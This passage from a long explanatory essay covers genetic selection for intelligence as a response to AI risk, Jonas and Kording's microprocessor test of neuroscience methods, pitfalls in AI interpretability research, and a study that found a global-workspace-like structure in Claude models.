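Scores also predict less well within families for a reason separate from the division by two. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. A score based on strangers picks up some of the effects of these circumstances. That part of the score doesn't help a couple choose between embryos, which would all grow up in much the same circumstances. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that predicts over 12% of the variation in IQ, which would mean a gain of 5.7 points. But The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the accuracy of current genetic scores for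 IQ at only 4.9%, which would bring the gain back to 3.6 points.

The first careful estimate, in Karavani, Zuk and colleagues' *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), was similar, with selection adding about 2.5 IQ points on average. The newest estimate comes from the company Nucleus Genomics, which announced a model called Vitruvian in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's founder said that the model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Without a score, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so their gain is half as large.

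In the table, asterisks mark figures worked out from the formula.

| Estimate | Variation predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | About 4%* | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| The Infinitesimal, current scores | 4.9% | 2.7 points* | 3.6 points* |
| The Infinitesimal, best possible score | 14% | 4.6 points* | 6 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 5 points | 7 points |

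Nucleus thus claims to predict more than The Infinitesimal considers possible. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings who had taken a reasoning test, then corrected for the test's unreliability, which may explain part of the difference. A noisy test makes a score look less accurate than it is, so the correction raises the percentage. This is a legitimate way to estimate underlying ability, but the figures come from the company's own whitepaper.

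Even a gain of seven points would be hard to notice in one child. The Infinitesimal mentions that when the same person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the results differ by 8 points on average. Height is easier to predict than IQ, but when Karavani's team checked 28 real families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the family's average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Selection also only changes which child the parents have, and doesn't make any particular person smarter.

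### Iterated selection and multiplex editing

Strong augmentation would need many rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the highest-scoring embryo, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, combine these with eggs and sperm from other high-scoring embryos, and select again. Each round would take months instead of a human generation. A variant would skip the embryos and select among cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this variant could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations for about $100,000. If the score predicts one ninth of the variation in IQ, each standard deviation of the score corresponds to √(1/9), or a third, of a standard deviation of IQ. That is 5 points, so an increase of ten standard deviations in the score would add about 50 points.

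That is less than half of the 105 points he wants for a child of average parents. With the 4.9% that The Infinitesimal reports for current scores, the same selection would add only about 33 points. Both figures also assume that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the range of people who have ever lived. Scientists have tested scores only on ordinary people, who have a mix of favourable and unfavourable variants, so a brain with nearly all the favourable ones might work brilliantly or badly.

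Multiplex editing would change many places in the DNA of one cell at once. It could add variants that neither parent has, but unlike selection, it requires knowing which variants affect IQ. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a genetic score can predict IQ using a marker that has no effect itself but sits next to a variant that does. Editing the marker would do nothing. Most variants also shift IQ by only a small fraction of a point, so a large gain might take hundreds of edits. If each of 300 edits independently had a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful error would be about 95%.

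Whichever method they use, researchers must end up with a cell that can become a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that help control which genes are active, and cells grown in a laboratory often have the wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. It is a problem in reproductive biology, so solving it wouldn't require understanding the brain either. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn human blood cells into eggs.

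### The law in 2026

Parents in the United States can already buy predictions of their embryos' intelligence. No federal law forbids it, and Live Science calls the business "dangerously underregulated". The main opposition comes from organizations that can't ban it. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. In September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the country's regulator has approved.

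Editing faces higher barriers. Since 2015, Congress has used spending laws to stop the US drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain and many other countries prohibit such pregnancies outright. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in whom he had tried to change a single gene to protect them from HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years.

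### Two decades to grow up

A child conceived today would not start work as a researcher until the late 2040s. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* calls time the biggest hurdle, since AGI might arrive within 15 years. The delay would be even longer for the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind, because nobody can yet make the cells they would grow from.

Supporters largely accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that augmented researchers would come too late if the next breakthrough in AI happens in 2028 or 2032. They want governments to stop the race to superintelligence first, and then give augmented researchers years or decades to work. They call the plan's success "very uncertain" and recommend exploring other plans as well. Benson-Tilsen also considers a pause important, but thinks that AGI may take several decades even without one. If so, having augmented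 people ten years earlier could still reduce the risk. He argues against working only on a pause, because delaying AGI helps only if people have some way out of the problem.

Genetic augmentation therefore helps only if AGI is slow to arrive or its development is paused. If there is a pause, augmentation has to be weighed against everything else that researchers could do in thirty years, including neuroscience.

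### What smarter people would do

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner, and Benson-Tilsen himself makes the case in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) that augmentation could increase the risk. New ideas speed up theoretical AI research a great deal, while regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, which intelligence speeds up less. Theoretical research is also hard to police because people can do it on ordinary computers.

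He had already made the case in favour in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). It rests on the intuition that people generally do more good when they are better able to understand and change the world. He also offers the reversal test, a short argument that he says isn't really a proof. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce existential risk, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making them more intelligent probably would. But someone who believes that AGI will kill everyone can't assume that a less intelligent humanity would be in more danger, since it might take centuries longer to build AGI. His stronger argument is that safe AI needs more new ideas than dangerous AI does, because people can build a dangerous system by trial and error but may have only one chance to get a superintelligent one right.

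Augmented people might also have bad aims of their own. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) argues that people whose IQs might exceed 300 seem harder to align than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humans come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions. They acknowledge the danger of a power grab, and suggest raising intelligence slowly, choosing people who are visibly kind, and putting them in well-designed institutions.

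This is reassuring about modest changes. But Benson-Tilsen's target requires augmented people to go beyond everyone else, and the further they go, the less we can rely on the similarity of their brains to ours. Nobody knows what most of the variants do, so nobody can rule out that some of them also affect the circuits for compassion that Byrnes hopes to find. Raising the score doesn't require neuroscience, but neuroscience could help check what else changes along with it.

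### Unequal access and other traits

City News Service puts the cost of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, and says that most customers are rich. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview feared that augmentation would widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots. Benson-Tilsen replies in his later essays that the technology should be open to everyone, which would also help the majority restrain a reckless few. Lower prices alone wouldn't make it open to everyone, because the scores work less well for people of non-European ancestry. Most of the data come from Europeans, so companies would also need data from many more populations.

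Many variants affect several traits. According to a press release about the study by Karavani and colleagues, the genes linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. There is an evolutionary reason to expect such drawbacks, because natural selection would probably have already spread any simple genetic change that made people smarter without one. Benson-Tilsen answers that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy was dangerous in a famine but makes little difference to someone with a full refrigerator.

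He also suggests selecting for health and sanity at the same time, which reduces the gain in intelligence. If parents give equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, the expected gain in each falls by a factor of √2, so the 3.6 points from ten embryos become about 2.6. Parents can select only against problems that somebody has measured, so the child, who can't consent to any of this, may be the first to discover other problems.

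## The microprocessor experiment: testing neuroscience's methods on a known machine

Interpreting AI depends on neuroscience only if neuroscientists' methods lead to correct explanations. That is hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the correct explanation of how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on a computer chip. Engineers designed the chip, so they know what every part of it does.

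### The chip and its games

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 switching transistors, much as neuroscientists trace a connectome. A transistor is a switch that lets one electrical signal control another. A simulation based on the traced wiring is accurate enough to run the original games.

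Jonas and Kording simulated the chip for ten seconds as it started up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour of an animal. The simulation was far too slow for anyone to play. But it gave them the state of every transistor at every moment, without any noise, which is the kind of data neuroscientists dream of.

An engineering student can explain such a chip in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that each hold one byte). The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

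### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does partly from what people or animals can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each of three games. In 1,565 cases the damage made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. It stopped two games in 200 cases and only one game in 186. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist who used the same reasoning as in brain studies might wrongly conclude that one of those 186 transistors is specifically for running Donkey Kong.

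An invented example shows why this would be a mistake. The chip adds binary numbers column by column and carries a 1 when a column overflows, as people do on paper. Suppose one transistor, when stuck on, wipes out the carry from the fourth column. The chip still gets 5 + 9 right, because this sum carries nothing out of that column. But 9 + 9 goes wrong:

1001 + 1001 = 10010 (18), which the damaged chip gives as 00010 (2)

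Donkey Kong may have to add 9 and 9 while it starts up, perhaps to find an address in memory. If the other two games don't need that carry, damaging the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. Anyone can repeat this result, but the transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong, and a fourth game might need it just as much.

Neuroscientists had anticipated this problem. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, from 2014, describes a fictional neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that people have hit with hammers. She finds that all the ones with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She learns that a computer needs its video card to show a picture, but not how the card makes one.

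Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, while they did so. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since almost anything an animal does involves many operations at once.

### Tuning curves, correlations and hidden dimensions

To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's recent spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. In the visual cortex, this would suggest that a cell helps to represent brightness, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors whose curves they showed dealt directly with brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from different stages of the game. If the chip does one kind of work while the screen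 is dark and another while it is bright, any transistor that switches on more often during one of them will look tuned to brightness.

They then examined 64 transistors together. Almost every pair was nearly uncorrelated, but the patterns across all 64 were very different from what independent transistors would produce. An adder can show the same effect with three wires. Suppose the first two are on or off at random, and the third is on only when the first two differ. Any two of the wires are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in real neurons. They often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

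Dimensionality reduction looks for a few signals that account for most of the activity. Jonas and Kording used six:

activity of transistor *i* at time *t* ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*h*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢ₆*h*₆(*t*)

Each *h* is one of the shared signals, each *w* is how strongly the transistor follows it, and none of these numbers may be negative. One signal closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. Both are important features of the chip, but knowing only that it has a clock and uses memory doesn't explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording also used their judgement in choosing six signals, the number that gave the most interpretable results.

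Other methods had mixed results. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A test of how parts influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running result, but when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A program that sorted transistors by their wiring found several "types", some of which corresponded to real roles, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

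The experiment shows that a scientist can have perfect data and get many results like those in published brain research without finding out how the system works. It doesn't show that the methods never work, because it covered only the first seconds of three games and, as Jonas and Kording point out, a brain is not a processor. They describe the experiment as a test of the naive use of these methods.

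### What researchers can see inside a network

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has long argued that people can take artificial networks apart and understand them. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine code that software produces from a programmer's source code. Interpretability researchers try to recover something like that source code. This makes the chip a good test case, but one big difference is that nobody wrote source code for a network, so researchers have no original to check their answers against.

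In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah lists reasons why artificial neural networks should be easier to understand than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli without laboratory work, and noise and fatigue don't affect the responses. They can also read the network's weights, which a connectome doesn't provide. In convolutional networks, reusing the same weights can cut the number of distinct neurons to study in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more.

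| | Living brain | Simulated chip | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some of the neurons, with noise | Every transistor | Every unit |
| Wiring | Partial maps in mammals, with uncertain strengths | Complete | Complete, with exact weights |
| Damaging a part | Often imprecise, and the brain may adapt | Exact and reversible | Exact and reversible |
| Repeating an experiment | The animal has changed since last time | Identical | Identical, on any copy |
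| Isolating one operation | Very difficult | Possible with custom programs, but not tried | Easier, because researchers choose the inputs |
| Correct explanation | Unknown | Known | Unknown |

These advantages remove the obstacles of noise, scarce data and unknown wiring, but Jonas and Kording had removed them too and still couldn't turn their results into an explanation. Network researchers' main additional advantage is that they can choose the task. They can give a language model ten thousand addition problems and nothing else, which is close to the experiment Jonas and Kording wished for.

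Researchers can also test their explanation of a part by building a replacement. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard: you understand a part if you can replace it with an artificial one that does the same job. Researchers came close to meeting this standard with the curve-detecting circuit of an image-recognition network. Their explanation started with tuning curves but went further, and they rebuilt the circuit by hand.

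### A dead fish and an untrained network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, but these were statistical false alarms. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of tiny cubes, and testing 50,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, will produce about 50. Many researchers at the time did not make the necessary correction for the number of tests.

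*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. It demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised so that it retained nothing from training. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. The first analysis looked for correlations between the model's activity and whether a review was favourable, and found many that passed the usual significance test. As with the salmon, correcting for the number of tests would remove them.

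A second analysis used a probe, a small classifier that learns to read information from a network's activity. The probe predicted the tone of the reviews better than chance, and a statistical correction doesn't remove this result. A random network scrambles words without erasing them, so "superb" still produces different activity from "dreadful", and the probe itself can learn to link that difference to tone. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network has worked anything out or uses the information.

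*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as a baseline, and trusting only results that exceed it. This is easy with a network, but neuroscientists can't randomly rewire a brain for comparison. Interpretability researchers can therefore learn from neuroscience's mistake and guard against it better than neuroscientists can.

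### Illusions that survive good statistics

A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. *Trading places*, a sceptical essay by the Harvard cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman (The Transmitter, March 2026), describes how this misleads people who try to locate a function. They stimulate or silence some units, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that these units are responsible, though changing weights elsewhere may alter the behaviour just as well. In 2023, for example, Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard method to locate where a language model stored a fact, and found that they could often change the fact by editing other layers.

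In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described another way to go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that changing a network's activity can switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose that a network's activity includes two numbers, *u* and *v*. *u* is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, but no later part of the network reads it. *v* is always 0, although the network would call any review favourable if *v* were 1. A different part of the network judges the reviews.

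A researcher suspects that the sum *u* + *v* holds the judgement, since it is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. To test this, she takes an unfavourable review and raises the sum to 1, dividing the change equally between the two numbers:

(*u*, *v*) = (−1, 0) → (0, 1)

She has put the network into a state that it never enters on its own. It now classifies the review as favourable, and she mistakenly believes she has found the place.

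Simplified descriptions of a network can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data such as strings of balanced brackets, then simplified the models' internal activity with methods like dimensionality reduction. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of input, but matched them less faithfully on inputs that required the models to generalise. This matters for safety because people most need an explanation of an AI's behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

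### A million subsets of twenty units

Many networks contain backups. If either of two units can do a job alone, silencing one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who silences one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. To find the pair, she has to silence both together. In the worst case she has to try every combination, and a network of *n* units has

2ⁿ subsets

Twenty units have 1,048,576 possible combinations, which a computer running a thousand tests a second could get through in under 18 minutes. Testing every combination of 40 units would take it about 35 years, and a language model has millions of units.

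A cleverer method might avoid most of these tests. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), using the mathematics of how fast a problem's difficulty grows with its size. They analysed many versions of the question of which units make up a circuit, for simple layered networks. Many versions were intractable, meaning that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Gershman stresses that this also applies to approximate answers. But Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

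The results apply to the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Delivery companies plan good routes, although finding the best route is intractable in the same sense. But a company can measure a route's length, whereas a researcher often can't tell how much a plausible circuit leaves out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this with automated methods that provide provable guarantees about the circuits they find.

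According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, current methods also usually save time by assuming that each small piece of a network does exactly one operation, and by looking for an algorithm that the researcher specified in advance. They are therefore likely to miss an algorithm that nobody thought of. Different ways of searching can also produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

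### Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to language models

The best-known loan from neuroscience to interpretability is sparse coding. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in V1 respond to short lines at particular angles. They had a computer describe small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns, and penalised it for using many patterns at once. In simplified form, it minimised

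|patch − Σ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ|² + *λ* Σ |*a*ᵢ|

where the *φ*'s are the patterns, the *a*'s are the amounts of each, and *λ* sets the price of using them. The computer knew nothing about the brain, but it learned patterns much like the ones that V1 cells prefer. This suggested that the cortex represents a scene with a few active cells out of many.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model has more concepts to represent than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that turns the model's activity *x* into a long list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list:

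*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*,  loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The loss has the same two parts as Olshausen and Field's formula. Suppose the activity of two units is (1, 1), and the autoencoder has learned the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the activity as A + B, with a sparsity penalty of 2, or as 1.41 × C, with a penalty of 1.41. Training will favor C because its penalty is lower. This is correct if the text is about C, but wrong if the text involves both A and B.

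In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from one of its Claude models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. This is much better evidence of function than a transistor's tuning, because the researchers predicted the effect of amplifying the feature and then observed it.

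The method's reputation has since declined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features in transformers with random weights, and other work in which the features often failed to generalise. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In 2026 sparse autoencoders remain useful for suggesting what a model might represent, but researchers need other experiments to confirm it.

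Sparse coding is weak evidence that interpretability needs neuroscience. Engineers working on signal compression developed closely related methods in the 1990s, and a sparse autoencoder would work equally well even if Olshausen and Field had been wrong about the cortex.

### Tools and standards

Gershman says his doubts should worry neuroscientists as well as AI researchers, because neuroscientists lack better tools and still use the ones that failed on the chip. He thinks of a causal explanation as a prediction that keeps working when someone intervenes. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can cause headaches, so a computer might learn to use headaches to predict when the symptoms ease. But curing the headache with a painkiller doesn't bring the symptoms back, which shows that the headache wasn't relieving them. He still values the exchange between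 the fields, mainly because it exposes the limits of their tools and assumptions.

Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, are more hopeful. They argue that critics of interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscientists have already faced, and that AI researchers should use what was learned. Vilas and Adolfi also worked on the discouraging mathematical work on circuits, so they recommend neuroscience knowing how hard the problem is.

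The two positions are closer than they look, because Gershman mainly criticises neuroscience's tools, while Vilas and colleagues also want to borrow its standards. They cite work on severe tests in brain imaging, meaning tests that an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. Trying more games would severely test the claim that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, and running a probe on a random network severely tests the probe. These standards are worth having, but they belong to experimental science in general, and AI researchers could have learned them from medicine or psychology.

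Gershman also observes that machine-learning researchers who don't borrow neuroscientists' tools often end up reinventing them. Borrowing may save time, but the reinvention is evidence against the strict claim that nobody could interpret AI without neuroscience. Interpretability research can now help neuroscience too. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, warns that neuroscientists who train large AI models on brain recordings may get predictions without insight. They would then need interpretability researchers to explain the models, because, as he puts it, "now we can't understand the model of the brain either".

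Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious thing that would have helped them was a better theory. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. Brain research can supply such hypotheses about AI, as global workspace theory has for a language model, but researchers still have to test them on the network itself.

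## Global workspace theory applied to a language model

*A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used global workspace theory to decide what to look for inside the company's Claude models. The theory tries to explain why people can report and reason with some of the information in their brains but not the rest. The researchers found a similar division in the models. Their study is the strongest example so far of brain research helping people to interpret AI.

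### A workspace in the brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He held that the brain contains many specialised processes, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, which work in parallel and mostly without our knowledge. They compete for a shared workspace that can hold very little at once. The brain broadcasts whatever wins to all the other processes, including those that produce speech. A driver may steer for ten minutes while thinking about dinner. If a child runs into the road, the sight of the child takes over the workspace, and the driver can brake, shout and later describe what happened.

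Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a claim about neurons. They proposed that neurons with long fibres, most common in areas such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex, amplify one representation and share it across the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the evidence in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* A picture shown too briefly for people to notice causes a wave of activity that soon dies out. When people do notice the picture, activity suddenly spreads about a quarter of a second after it appears, and then persists. The theory's supporters call this ignition. At the threshold of awareness, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, with little in between. The workspace's limited capacity shows in an experiment where people busy watching a ball game failed to see someone in a gorilla suit.

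The theory has had mixed results in a tougher kind of test, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each one predicts. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published such a test in *Nature*, comparing the theory with integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. The consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters. As workspace theorists had predicted, prefrontal activity carried information about the kind of thing people saw. But it mostly did not increase again when the picture disappeared, and it carried little information about some details that people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. One of the rival theory's main predictions also failed.

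Anthropic's researchers were therefore borrowing a theory that many neuroscientists dispute. But a theory that is wrong about brains can still suggest the right experiment on a language model.

### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checks key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The sign of consciousness that psychologists rely on most is whether a person can report something, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that make the model ready to produce a particular word, even if it never does.

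For every token it processes, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token it could produce next. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in the list *h* at layer *ℓ* would change the final list, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

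*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Multiplying a list from layer *ℓ* by *J*_ℓ and then applying the model's last step gives a ranking of words. The researchers named this tool the Jacobian lens because a table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.

The averaging separates what a pattern stands for from what it does in one particular text. If a pattern makes the word "Paris" more likely in a travel guide and less likely in a recipe, the two effects cancel. A pattern that stands for Paris makes the word more likely in most texts, so its effect remains in the average.

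The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the model's activity. Typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The J-space consists of all the patterns made by adding a few of these directions together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and it has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

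### Testing the predictions

The researchers had defined the J-space in terms of speech, so a link between the two was to be expected. They took four further properties to test from global workspace theory. The model should be able to bring a concept into the J-space on request, reason with it there and use it for many purposes, but should not need the J-space for routine work.

To test reasoning, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

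| Predicted property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Ask the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and swap the item's direction for another | The new item was among the model's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| The model can control it | Ask the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appeared in the lens; without such instructions, target concepts almost never did |
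| The model reasons with it | Swap the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials (54% for Haiku 4.5) |
| Many processes can use it | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and so on | The answer matched in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Routine work doesn't need it | Swap Spanish for French while the model works on a Spanish passage | The model said the passage was in French but went on writing in Spanish |

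The result for many processes is the weakest. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

The spider result might also have occurred because the direction for "spider" includes a little of the direction for "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers, before the model had computed the number of legs.

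A more important control tested whether the J-space is special. The researchers built a second representation of each middle step without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over texts that implied the concept. They then split it into the part inside the J-space, typically 10–15% of the variation, and the rest. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 28% fell to 6%. This control makes the illusion described in the last section, in which an experimenter activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use, less likely but doesn't rule it out.

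Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify texts as favourable or unfavourable and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them in the J-space.

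### What the theory contributed

The method doesn't come from neuroscience. It requires a thousand texts, some calculus, and access to the model's activity and weights. It improves on the logit lens, an older tool that applies the model's last step directly to the middle layers. Neuroscientists couldn't use the method on a person, and Dehaene and Naccache call the swapping experiment "a dream for neuroscientists".

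Gurnee and colleagues used the theory to decide which properties to look for together. They acknowledge that others had already found several parts of the structure, mostly without the theory. One team had used the logit lens to find the unstated middle step of a question and to change the answer. Another had found English words in the middle layers of a model that was working in other languages. Researchers could have asked what else these representations do, and might eventually have found the same structure without the theory. But the theory gave Gurnee and colleagues a reason to ask this immediately and to predict that routine tasks would be unaffected.

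It also suggested experiments that an engineer would have been less likely to try. Dehaene and Naccache read an early draft and proposed tests that they use on people. In one resulting experiment, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country described or any other country. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected how well the model named France when asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The model apparently needs the concept there to avoid saying the word.

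Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition. The researchers blended the inputs for two countries, *A* and *B*, in a sentence about where someone's sister wanted to travel:

input = (1 − *α*)·*B* + *α*·*A*

In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly as *α* rose from 0 to 1. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it jumped from one country to the other, much as the theory predicts. The workspace also has limited room. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any one layer. By comparison, people can usually hold three or four items in working memory.

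Other parts of the theory didn't transfer. In the brain, signals loop between areas to keep a thought active, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The researchers also didn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules. Most of what did transfer concerns what people can do with information they are aware of, which psychologists can study without recording neurons. Ignition is the main exception. The study is therefore better evidence that cognitive science as a whole is useful than that brain recordings are.

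Searching for a list of expected properties can also make a model's representations seem more unified than they are. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who were among the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, distinguish three claims of increasing strength in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Most of them work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible consciousness of AI. The first claim is that the model has a set of representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters and how it is used. The third is that the stream is a full workspace that connects separate modules. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The lens selects directions that influence later words, so it could have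 collected representations that have little else in common.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. This matters because Anthropic studied its own models, whose weights it doesn't release.

### Looking for the brain's language areas in a model

AI researchers have also borrowed a laboratory procedure from neuroscience. To find a person's language areas, neuroscientists scan her brain while she reads sentences and then strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences form her language network. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes this network as dedicated to language.

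In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the same comparison on 18 language models. When they switched off the small fraction of units that responded most selectively to sentences, the models became much worse at language tasks. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. This control makes the result better evidence than a study of a patient with brain damage can usually provide.

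*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) found a large difference of this kind in Llama 3, although it used another method to choose the units. The study removed units that seemed important for a particular part of speech and counted how often the part of speech changed. For verbs, it changed in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% when random units were removed. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%.

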